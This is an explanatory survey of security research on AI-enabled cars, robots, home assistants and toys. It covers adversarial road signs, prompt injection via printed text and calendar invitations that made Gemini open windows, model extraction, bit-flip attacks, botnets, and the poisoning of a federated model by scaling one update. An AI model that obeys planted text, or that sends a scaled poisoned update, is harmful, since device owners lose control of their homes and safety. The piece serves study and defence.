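In a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues tried three attack methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not say which four, but they name five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry. None of the methods had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them with advice from the original developers. They prepared each attack on two public detectors, which gave six versions per sign.

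Each car drove at 5 miles per hour towards an altered sign on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The researchers tried every combination of attack, car and sign three times.

| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign, out of 6 | Did the car remember a sign for 60 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 | Yes |
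| C2 | 25 mph speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph speed limit | 0 | Yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67 percent) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent on unfamiliar models. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. One was a version of RP2, the method with the poorest record on unfamiliar models. FTE had the best record and had already fooled a real vehicle, but it failed on all four cars. Laboratory success rates are therefore a poor guide to which cars an attack will fool.

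With only three runs, an attack that works one time in three would still fail every time in about 30 percent of cases. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate seems high because it counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, while the researchers tested one model from each of four. They also tested only in bright sunshine and recorded what the dashboard displayed, not whether a car would have failed to brake.

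### Why a car's memory matters

One reason for the low success rate may be that cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's location.

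With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. Suppose there are ten such moments and the stickers hide the sign with a probability of 0.9 at each, independently of the others. The sign then stays hidden for the whole approach with a probability of

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

A fake sign, by contrast, needs only one detection. If a poster fools the detector with a probability of just 0.1 at each moment, it succeeds at least once with a probability of

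$$1-0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Successive camera pictures resemble each other, so the moments are not independent and the real numbers would differ. But the effect can be large. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to take memory into account, some that had success rates of roughly 50 to 90 percent by the old measure fell to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker had the model's weights.

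However, memory cannot fully explain the results on the four cars. The attacks fooled only one car, and that car did remember stop signs. The only car without a memory resisted every attack. The commercial models may differ from the public detectors that the researchers used to prepare the attacks, but outsiders cannot inspect the commercial models to check.

The same memory could make fake signs more dangerous, because even a brief false detection would stay in memory until the car passed the spot. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars.

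### Printed text as an instruction

A sign detector can only choose from a fixed list of signs. Some experimental vehicles and robots instead use vision-language models, which process images and text together and can plan what to do next. These models also process any other writing in view, such as an advertisement or a note on a table, so printed text can work as a prompt injection.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested whether a driving model could be misled, using edited pictures of real streets. The model received views from six cameras and an instruction from the user, then chose a driving action. In one example, it misread an advertisement as a direction and chose to turn right. In another, the user told it to drive forward, and it chose to do so despite a "Road Closed" sign.

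A car therefore needs to follow some of the text around it and ignore the rest. The paper proposes a defence that judges whether text is relevant and consistent with the rest of the scene. With this defence, the model disregarded the advertisement and decided to drive on. In a simulated emergency landing, a drone using the defence also rejected misleading text about a rooftop because there were people on the roof. These individual examples show that such mistakes can happen but not how often, and the driving examples did not involve a moving car.

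Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, studied robots that sort objects. They placed 20 different texts in the robot's view. Some looked like ordinary signs, while others redefined the task, claimed to come from someone in authority or contradicted the user's command. The researchers also compared three defences:

- Changing the model's own instructions was 75 to 100 percent effective, depending on the model.
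- A two-stage check was 85 to 100 percent effective.
- Masking all text before the picture reached the model was 100 percent effective.

Masking is the most reliable of the three defences but would be useless in a car that has to read road signs. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that their defences may also hinder a robot that needs to read labels.

Planted text may be harder for a model to reject when it suits its surroundings. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 vision-language models as assistants for wearable cameras. In this setting, planted text might make the assistant send a user the wrong way to an exit. Attacks worked best when the user needed a judgement or practical guidance, and their success depended partly on how well the text fitted the scene. A defence that checks only for strange or out-of-place sentences would probably miss many of these attacks.

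### When a home assistant reads a stranger's message

A home assistant built on a language model may read its owner's messages and also control the lights, locks and heating. When the owner asks about today's appointments, the model uses a calendar tool to get a list of events, including their titles. Anyone with the owner's email address can send an invitation and choose its title.

A title can therefore contain a prompt injection that makes the model use another tool, such as one that opens the windows. The window motor then receives a valid command from an assistant that has permission to send it. A strong password does not prevent this, because the attacker never logs in.

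In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants by planting text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, then asking the assistant ordinary questions about them. They carried out 14 attack scenarios across Gemini's website, its mobile app and Google Assistant, all on their own accounts. In the physical scenarios, the assistant opened an apartment's windows and turned on the boiler. In others, it deleted appointments, leaked emails, revealed the user's location or started a video stream through Zoom.

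Some of the attacks affected only the current conversation. Others changed the assistant's long-term memory, so the planted text could influence later conversations too. The Zoom attack used a separate app on the phone. When an assistant can open other apps, an attacker can use them in addition to the assistant's own functions.

Nassi and colleagues rated the risks with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. To estimate how likely each attack is, they scored it from 0 to 3 on six factors and averaged the scores. The factors are the equipment, skill, knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs, how often the attack is possible, and what the victim has to do.

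For example, consider an attack that works at any time and needs only a laptop, no special skill and less than a day of preparation. It would score 3 on each of those four factors. It would score 2 for knowledge if the attacker needed the victim's email address, and 2 for the victim's part if the victim had to ask about upcoming meetings. The average is

$$\frac{3+3+3+3+2+2}{6}\approx 2.7$$

A likelihood score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". The researchers then combined the likelihood with the worst harm the attack could do to the victim's finances, daily life, safety or privacy. Opening a window counts as severe harm because a burglar could get in, so a very likely attack that opens a window would be a very high risk.

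They rated 73 percent of the threats they analysed as high to critical. This is a share of threat types, not of users in danger or of attempts that succeed. It also depends on a rather strict scale, in which switching off the lights counts as moderate harm, enough for a high rating if the attack is easy. The high rating for opening windows is more convincing.

The researchers reported their findings to Google on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. Google then added more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers to detect prompt injection. Nassi and colleagues estimate that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. In a statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working products.

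Asking the owner to confirm an action is probably the most useful of these measures for windows and locks, because the owner can still refuse after the planted text has misled the model. Confirming every change to a lamp would quickly become annoying. The study used versions of Gemini from early 2025, so the exact attacks may no longer work, but the problem can arise in any assistant that reads outside text and controls devices in the same session.

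This attack depended on the learned model's failure to separate information from commands. Nassi and colleagues hope their study will change attitudes, as the 2015 remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee did for connected cars. Like most known ways to take over household robots, the Jeep attack went through ordinary networked software and did not need a learned model.

### Robot vacuums and the missing ownership check

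In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He extracted the token that identified him to DJI's servers as the vacuum's owner. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal could have watched and listened to strangers in their homes through the vacuums' cameras and microphones, and looked at floor plans.

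The fault was in the server that passed messages between the vacuums and DJI (DroneXL, 2026). It checked that users had logged in but did not limit them to messages from their own devices. According to Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of*, DJI said it had fixed the problem with two updates on February 10, 2026. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum communicated, which may have saved him time, but he did not need to mislead any model in the vacuum.

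A researcher who calls himself tokay0 found a similar fault in Shark vacuums. Each vacuum has a digital certificate that identifies it to the company's cloud service. On some models, the certificate also gave permission to send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same region. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) describes how tokay0 took the certificate from one of his own vacuums and used it to control another he had bought as a target, watching its live camera while it drove around.

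Mirchandani (2026), in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, wrote that the flaw affected millions of devices, but tokay0 verified a smaller number. He counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region over 24 hours. Of these, 673,816 (44 percent) sent a type of reply suggesting that they could run his commands, though he did not test the commands on them. The true number could be higher, because he watched only one region for one day.

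SharkNinja, the manufacturer, received details of the fault in March 2026 and fixed it on its servers on July 20, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Owners did not have to install anything, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the fault. As with the Romo, the attack did not depend on a learned model. An attacker needed one vacuum to get a certificate, but buying one was enough to reach many homes.

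### Unitree's walking robots

A walking robot can do more damage than a robot vacuum if a stranger controls it. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. Someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot through the function that connects it to Wi-Fi, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The compromised robot could then spread the attack to others nearby.

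MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027*, the public record of the flaw, explains that the Unitree robots share firmware that could run text from the Wi-Fi settings as a command. This resembles prompt injection, in which data is also treated as an instruction. But the Unitree fault was in ordinary code, so a programmer can fix this kind of fault by checking the input. That is much harder to do reliably for a language model that has to accept free text.

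In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. One began over Bluetooth, where the robot accepted a stranger's initial contact but required a secret key for the next steps. Unitree's cloud service gave out that key without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme could then run his own programs on the computer that controls the motors, camera and speaker.

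Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. He also showed that the attack could spread automatically from one robot to another, but he tested this only on two robots in the same room. These tests do not show how many robots in use were exposed.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* notes that no firmware fix had yet been confirmed when Laflamme published on August 27. Unitree released firmware on September 1 that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not verified this himself. None of this required attacking the models that help the robots walk or see.

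Such faults are common among disclosed robot flaws. Modern Robotics reports on a database launched in December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON. Of its 255 records specific to robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in or waiting for the user to do anything. By the group's own assessment, 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical safety. The database covers only disclosed flaws, so it cannot show what share of household robots are vulnerable.

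### Talking toys

Bondu sells a soft toy that uses AI to chat with children. In January 2026, security researchers found that anyone with a Gmail account could log in to the company's web console and read more than 50,000 chat logs, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reports that the logs came from virtually every child who had used the toy.

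Bondu quickly shut down the console and found no evidence that anyone except the researchers had misused it, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. The OECD's monitor counts the case as an AI incident because the toy's AI system produced and stored the conversations. The security fault was an ordinary failure to restrict access, but the language model made the leak worse because a toy that can hold a conversation collects more private information than one that plays recorded phrases.

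Machine learning mattered more in the case of Eilik and Eiliko, small companion robots made by the Chinese company Energize Lab. The robots send speech to servers in Beijing, where a language model called Qwen writes the replies. Azdoufal, who had found the Romo fault, discovered that some of the company's systems had no login check. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* reports that he could read conversations, change a robot's voice and personality, and replace Qwen with another model. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) says the exposed robots were apparently the company's whole active fleet.

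Azdoufal demonstrated the takeover on a robot belonging to Sean Hollister, a journalist at The Verge. After Azdoufal changed the robot's memory and model, it called Hollister "Martha" and told him that his parents had died in a car accident, according to Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*. It also warned against people with green hair and claimed that the Earth was flat. When someone disagreed that the Earth was flat, it replied that it had checked this itself.

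Because login checks were missing, a stranger could gain access to the robot without attacking its language model, and could then use the model to manipulate the owner. Someone who takes over a simple toy has to supply each false sentence, but a few changes to this robot's memory and instructions affected its later answers, including its replies to objections. Owners would have had no obvious sign that another model was producing the answers.

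The Verge counted about 13 million exposed conversations, while Cybernews gives 8.3 million from Azdoufal's own report, and the difference is unexplained. The systems also built profiles of users from their conversations, including names, ages and family relationships. More than 31,000 of these profiles belonged to children in the United States. Clubic adds that Azdoufal had previously gained access to large numbers of baby monitors and cameras made by Meari. The fact that one person found so many open systems suggests that such faults are not especially hard to find.

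Energize Lab apologised, closed outside access and disabled the interface that let strangers change the robots' replies, according to Mynet's *Türkiye'de de satılıyor! Yapay zekâlı oyuncaklarda büyük tehlike*. It also suspended the long-term memory feature. Cybernews reports evidence that hackers had broken into one of the company's servers before Azdoufal's discovery, but this does not show that they changed what any robot said to a child.

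## What can someone do who has the device in hand?

Both robot-vacuum attacks began with a device that the researcher owned. Owning a product also helps someone attack the model inside it. When a model runs on a company's server, outsiders can only send it inputs and see the outputs, and the company can limit queries or block a suspicious customer. A model inside a product must be in the product's storage, and in its memory whenever it runs. The owner, a thief or an enemy who has recovered a crashed drone can copy the storage and repeat an experiment for months without anyone noticing.

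Makers accept this because a model on the device works without a network connection, responds quickly and does not need to send private data to a server.

### Copying the model from storage

The easiest way to copy a model is to open the file that contains it. Anyone can download a phone app and unpack it with free tools. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) unpacked 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores. Of the 1,468 apps that ran models on the phone, 602 (41 percent) left their models unencrypted.

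Encryption gave the models limited protection. A phone has to decrypt a model before running it, so Sun and colleagues ran the apps and searched the phone's memory for the decrypted copy. This worked for about two thirds of the apps with encrypted models that they analysed. The 18 different models they extracted affected 347 apps, because many apps use the same purchased model. They contacted 12 major vendors, and five replied. Two were unaware of the leaks or their impact, and two knew about the problem but had no good solution.

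A newer measurement suggests that little has changed. In *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 model files in them, of which 48.81 percent were unprotected. Many of the files were duplicates, and among the roughly 3,000 distinct models, 33.83 percent were unprotected.

However, when they searched memory for ten encrypted models, they did not get a complete, usable copy of any of them. Some obstacles were mundane, such as banking apps that would not start the model without a local bank account. Ten models are also too few to show that encryption now works better than it did in 2020.

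A copied model file may not be usable by itself, because the app's own code prepares the inputs and interprets the outputs. A tool called DeMistify extracts that code together with the model. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, DeMistify could reuse the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 top apps.

People can copy some models without buying the device. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files and related data that Apple builds into its operating systems, many of them from system images that anyone can download. It found readable weights in 368 of them. This count may be somewhat high, because 43 of the 281 raw weight files it includes passed only a weak test, in which every sampled value was the same.

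These studies all cover phones, tablets, computers and television boxes. Reading the storage of a car or an industrial controller usually takes more work, so the percentages may not apply to those machines.

### Inferring a model from a chip's emissions

If the model file is encrypted or locked inside a chip, an attacker can try a side channel, a physical effect that reveals something about the computation. A chip's power use varies with what it is calculating, and the changing current produces an electromagnetic field. The layers of a neural network differ in how much work they do and in what pattern, so a probe held close to the chip can record a recognisable signal for each layer.

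In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) used this method on Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running neural networks in small devices. They removed the cooling fan and heat sink from a development board, found the spot on the chip with the strongest signal and recorded it while a model ran. They then worked out the model's configuration one layer at a time. For each layer, they ran up to 5,530 possible configurations on the same chip and chose the one whose signal best matched the unknown layer's.

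The method identified the layer settings of 18 real-world models with an average accuracy of 99.91 percent. Its mistakes were small, such as detecting 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. It takes about three hours per layer, so a model with 28 layers would take three and a half days and one with 242 layers about a month.

NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* claims that the technique recreated a stolen model with 99.91 percent accuracy, but the attack recovered only the model's structure, not its weights. The weights hold what a model has learned, so an attacker would still need training data or another way to get them. The researchers also had to assume that the attacker could guess some of the connections between layers.

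Earlier side-channel attacks recovered some weights, often from simple microcontrollers or research hardware. One obtained the weights of only the first two layers. *Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel* reports success rates of up to 96.7 percent using only the power consumption of an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for running models. That figure is for a "closed world" setting, which normally means that the target is one of a known set of models. The best result in the more realistic "open world" setting was 87.5 percent.

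Emissions can also reveal the data a device is processing. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU to recover the model's inputs, which in some devices are medical images or biometric data.

Side-channel attacks are harder to carry out than their success rates suggest. Kurian and colleagues needed a motorised probe station, a high-end oscilloscope and the ability to run their own models on the target board. Nayan and colleagues tested a tool that infers a model's structure from memory activity. They reproduced its published results, but the tool failed on models from real apps. An attacker who can read the model file has no reason to use a side-channel attack.

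### Preparing an evasion attack on a copy

An attacker with a copy of the weights can calculate which changes to an input will cause the model to make errors, and can test as many versions as they like. The RP2 stickers worked far more often on the model used to design them than on other models, so an attacker with an exact copy of the target model may succeed more often.

The models extracted in *Mind Your Weight(s)* included ones for face recognition and liveness detection, which checks that a live person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. Sun and colleagues warn that a leaked model makes such checks easier to bypass. Sometimes an attacker may not need the product's own model, because if the developer adapted a public model, the attacker can practise on the original. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes earlier research that compared models in Android apps with those in TensorFlow Hub,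 a public library.

Once the attack works on the copy, the attacker can use it against every product that contains the same model. Agyemang and colleagues tested this on Apple's filter for text messages, which sorts them into categories such as promotions and transactions. They inserted zero-width spaces, which readers cannot see, into 20 messages and changed the labels of 13 in the Indian English version of the filter. The iPhone and iPad used identical copies of this model, and the altered messages produced exactly the same outputs on both.

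A changed label does not necessarily mean that a scam reaches the user, and the researchers did not measure where the messages ended up. Even without an attack, the filter mislabelled eight or nine of ten invented phishing messages as transactional. More generally, the researchers found that identical models fail in the same ways.

An attack on a camera is harder to transfer from the copy to the product, as the road-sign tests showed, but an attacker can buy the same car and test the attack on it first.

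### Changing the weights

Someone who controls a device can also alter its model. Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in the weights of an Apple model that predicts how the user will interact with the device. This reversed the model's output for seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie for the eighth. They used a virtual iPhone, jailbroken to remove Apple's restrictions. An attacker with that much control could also change the ordinary software, although a slightly altered model may be harder to notice than a new program.

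The researchers did not report this result to Apple, so Apple did not assess it. They did report a crash and two leaks of internal information, and Apple replied that none of these crossed a security boundary.

Altering one device affects only that device, and it affects other people only if the attacker sells it or returns it to its owner. An evasion attack prepared on a copy of the model can affect thousands of devices, so the copy is probably more useful to most attackers than the altered device.

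An attacker can also change weights while they are in memory, without touching the stored file. How much damage one wrong bit does depends on how the device stores numbers. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for the sign s, eight bits for the exponent E and 23 bits for the fraction m. Its value is normally

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times (1+m)$$

For the number 0.5, s and m are 0 and E is 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives 11111110, or 254. The number is now

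$$2^{254-127} = 2^{127} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{38}$$

Trained weights are usually smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it makes the weight enormous. That weight's term in the sum is then far larger than all the others, so the model's output no longer depends on most of what the sensor measured.

Many small devices save space by storing each weight as an 8-bit integer from −128 to 127, which the model multiplies by a fixed scale. Flipping the top bit changes the integer by 128, and flipping any other bit changes it by less. If the scale is 0.01 and the stored integer is 50, flipping the top bit changes the weight from 0.50 to −0.78. That is a large error for one weight, but an attacker would probably need to flip several well-chosen bits to ruin a network with millions of weights.

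### GPUHammer and the limits of error correction

An attacker can cause such flips with a technique called Rowhammer. Computer memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Rapidly reading one row many thousands of times can drain charge from a neighbouring row and flip some of its bits before the memory refreshes them.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. They flipped eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card, then tried four of these flips on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. In this format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

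Two of the four flips could hit that bit. One of them lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, from 80.26 to 0.08 percent, slightly worse than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other four models did about as badly. The remaining two flips hit the fraction and had almost no effect. None of the eight flips hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the 32-bit example above has been calculated but not demonstrated on this card.

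The attacker in this experiment runs an ordinary program on a GPU shared with the victim, as some cloud services allow, and does not need to hold the device. The danger is therefore greatest for products that send data to a shared server for inference. The researchers found no bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or an A100 server card, and they did not test the computers inside cars or robots.

Nvidia confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek, and recommended error-correcting code (ECC) memory. ECC stores extra check bits, which let the GPU repair a single wrong bit in each small block of data. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent and used about 6.5 percent of the memory.

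This fix worked for about a year. Lin, Qu and colleagues (*GPUThor*, 2026) then caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the same model of card with ECC off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. ECC can detect two wrong bits but not repair them, and it can miss three.

With ECC on, the new attack crashed the GPU about once an hour. After four days of preparation, it also let an ordinary user take full control of the host computer in less than two minutes. The researchers did not aim this attack at a model's weights, but someone with full control could change them directly. They informed Nvidia in April 2026, and Nvidia asked them to wait until August 25 before publishing. The attack worked on all four workstation cards they tested from the same generation, but not on the newer cards they tested. The researchers recommend stronger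 error correction and memory that counts how often each row is read, although the overhead of such protections on GPUs is still largely unknown.

### What encryption, secure boot and protected execution stop

| Protection | What it stops | What it does not stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Reading the model from an app package or a copied storage chip | Copying the decrypted model from memory | 0.02 seconds to decrypt 1 megabyte on a Pixel 6 phone |
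| Secure boot | Starting the device with altered software | Copying the model; changes made after start-up | A check at every start and a key built into the hardware |
| Protected execution | Other programs reading the model while it runs | Side channels; misleading inputs | Slower inference, suitable hardware and much engineering work |
| ECC memory | Single flipped bits | Several flips in one block | 3 to 10 percent of speed on an A6000 |

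Encryption adds so little delay on a phone that speed hardly explains why so many apps lack it. Nayan and colleagues, who measured the delay on the Pixel 6, suspect that developers lack suitable tools, since most available protections work only with one vendor's software. A simple sensor would take longer than a phone to decrypt a model. The device also has to contain the key or be able to fetch it, so a determined owner may find the key too.

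With secure boot, a device checks the maker's digital signature before it runs any software. Apple extends this to its built-in models by keeping them in a sealed part of the storage and checking the seal at start-up. The system does not check each file again when it loads a model, so the 16-byte change worked once the jailbreak had suspended the seal. Checking the weights at every load would catch such a change but add a short delay, and an attacker with full control could switch that check off too.

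Protected execution runs a program in a part of the processor that the rest of the system cannot read. This part is often too small or too slow for a whole neural network. A system called ShadowNet therefore runs the main multiplications on the ordinary GPU, with disguised weights, and the remaining steps in the protected part. Nayan and colleagues got it working on small models in an emulator, but only after much manual preparation. Calculating directly on encrypted data would make a protected part unnecessary, but it is still far too slow for practical use.

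Kurian and colleagues suggest hiding a chip's emissions by adding dummy operations or randomly reordering the layers. Dummy operations use extra time and energy, which are scarce in a battery-powered device.

None of these measures prevents the owner from feeding a device thousands of inputs and training an imitation on its outputs. One proposed defence gives misleading answers to inputs that don't resemble normal use, and in tests it cut the imitation's accuracy to 14.3 percent. But Nayan and colleagues point out that it can mistake a genuine but unfamiliar object for an attack. In a car, the defence could then give the braking system a wrong answer about a real obstacle.

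## What changes when many devices share a network and a model?

An attacker who has practised on one device still has to reach the others, and a network can provide that access, often through a server that every device trusts. The network can also make thousands of devices fail at once. If the devices train a shared model together, one malicious participant can influence the model they all use.

### How one flaw opens a whole fleet

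One missing permission check on the maker's side exposed the Romo and Shark vacuums in thousands of homes. A factory password that owners never change has a similar effect because it is the same on every unit. According to the U.S. Justice Department, criminals installed a program called Moobot on Ubiquiti routers that still had publicly known administrator passwords. Hackers from Russian military intelligence then used Moobot to turn the routers into a spying network.

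A botnet is a group of infected devices controlled by one operator. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets: Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The four botnets had infected more than 3 million devices in total, including video recorders, webcams and routers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. The operators sold access to other criminals, who flooded computers with traffic to knock them offline and sometimes demanded money. Some floods reached about 30 terabits per second. That is about 10 megabits per second for each of 3 million devices, which many home connections can supply.

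Home routers normally block connections that start outside, so a stranger cannot contact a television box directly. Kimwolf got past this barrier through residential proxies, which are services that rent out home internet connections. They route a customer's traffic through a device in the home, often without the owner's knowledge, so that it appears to come from an ordinary household. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) explains that a flaw in many of these services let Kimwolf reach other devices on the same home network. Many of those devices required no login. The Hacker News (2026) reports that at least 67 percent of the devices in the botnet had an unprotected debugging service on by default.

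Estimates of Kimwolf's size depend on what people count. In January 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) put it at more than 2 million devices. Synthient, a company that tracks proxy services, saw about 12 million internet addresses a week, but a home's address can change, so one device may account for several. The botnet also reached beyond homes. Later that month, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that nearly 25 percent of the customers of Infoblox, a security firm, had looked up a Kimwolf-related domain since October 2025. A lookup does not show how many of a customer's devices were compromised, or whether the attacker could reach anything important from them.

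Some devices are infected before anyone plugs them in. In *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity*, the FBI warned in June 2025 that BADBOX 2.0 spread through software installed before purchase and through apps that owners had to download during set-up. It affected television boxes, projectors, digital picture frames and car entertainment systems. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* concludes with high confidence that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of television boxes, built a backdoor into its own firmware and sold access to criminals. Here "backdoor" means a hidden entrance in ordinary software, not a backdoor in a model. It let the operators install apps, run commands and capture the screen. Krebs on Security reports that the same malware was also found in telehealth devices.

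| Botnet | Reported size | Way in | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimwolf | Over 2 million devices | Unprotected devices, reached through home proxies | Traffic floods, relaying criminals' traffic |
| BADBOX 2.0 | Over 10 million | Installed before purchase or during set-up | Advertising fraud, home proxies |
| XCPE | Over 1.3 million | Built into the firmware | Advertising fraud, home proxies |

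The figure for BADBOX 2.0 comes from Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). The botnet sizes cannot be added because one box may belong to several botnets. None of these takeovers required an attack on a learned model.

### Why shared flaws make failures coincide

Suppose a company has 10,000 devices, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The company can expect about 100 failures a year. The standard deviation, a measure of the usual variation, is about 10, so more than 130 failures in a year would be very unusual, and 150 spares would nearly always be enough.

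Now suppose that the 10,000 devices never fail individually but share one flaw, which has a 1 percent chance of appearing in a given year and disables them all. The average is still 100 failures a year. But in 99 years out of 100 no devices fail, and in the remaining year they all fail together, so the spares are useless in either case.

For n devices that each fail with probability p, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

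$$\sigma=\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]}$$

where ρ is the correlation between any two devices. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. In the example, σ rises from about 10 to about 995. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small trial, raises it to about 100. Testing a few dozen devices can therefore give a good estimate of the average number of failures and still miss the risk of a very bad year.

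Copies of one model can make the same mistakes at the same time, even without an attacker. The altered text messages that fooled Apple's filter on an iPhone produced identical outputs on an iPad, and an unusual kind of snowfall could cause errors on the same morning in every car that uses the same model to interpret camera images.

### Could a botnet black out a power grid?

Electricity grids rely on failures and habits being mostly independent. Millions of people switch appliances on and off at different times, so total demand changes smoothly and power stations can follow it. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Extra demand can also overload transmission lines. When one line disconnects to prevent damage, its load moves to others, which may then disconnect too.

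In *BlackIoT* (2018), Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor simulated an attacker who switches on many high-power appliances at once. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1 percent rise in demand set off a chain of line failures that cut off 86 percent of the load. The attacker would have needed about 210,000 air conditioners drawing 1 kilowatt each, or 210 megawatts in total.

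Later simulations gave different results on how well a grid would cope. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) modelled protective equipment in more detail, on a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. Attacks could split the grid or force it to disconnect some customers automatically, but the protections prevented a complete blackout in a wide variety of cases. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah replied in *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) that an attacker who knew the state of the grid could do more harm by switching appliances on when and where the grid was weakest. Whether an attack causes a blackout therefore seems to depend on the attacker's knowledge of the grid as well as the number of devices.

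The known botnets would be poor tools for this. If a television box draws 10 watts, 3 million of them use 30 megawatts, a seventh of what the air conditioners would add. Boxes that are already running would add almost nothing. The devices would also have to be on the same grid, but The Hacker News reports that most Kimwolf infections are in four countries on two continents. An attacker would need heaters, air conditioners or car chargers, or access to a company that controls them.

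In April 2026, Itron, which makes smart meters and serves more than 7,700 utilities in 100 countries, discovered an intruder in its computer networks. It reported no disruption to its operations, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Thousands of utilities depend on this one supplier, but there is no sign that the intruder could control anyone's electricity.

### How devices train a shared model

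In federated learning, many participants train one model without sending their raw data to a central server. The server sends everyone the current model. Each participant trains it on local data and returns an update, a list of the changes to the weights. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and begins another round.

With equal participants, the new weights are

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

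where n is the number of participants and Δ is the update from each. Suppose there are ten participants and one of the weights is 0.50. Nine participants are satisfied and send a change of 0. The attacker wants the weight to be 0.90, a change of 0.40, and therefore sends 10 × 0.40 = 4.0. Dividing by ten gives exactly 0.40. By multiplying an update by n, one participant can cancel the averaging and set the result.

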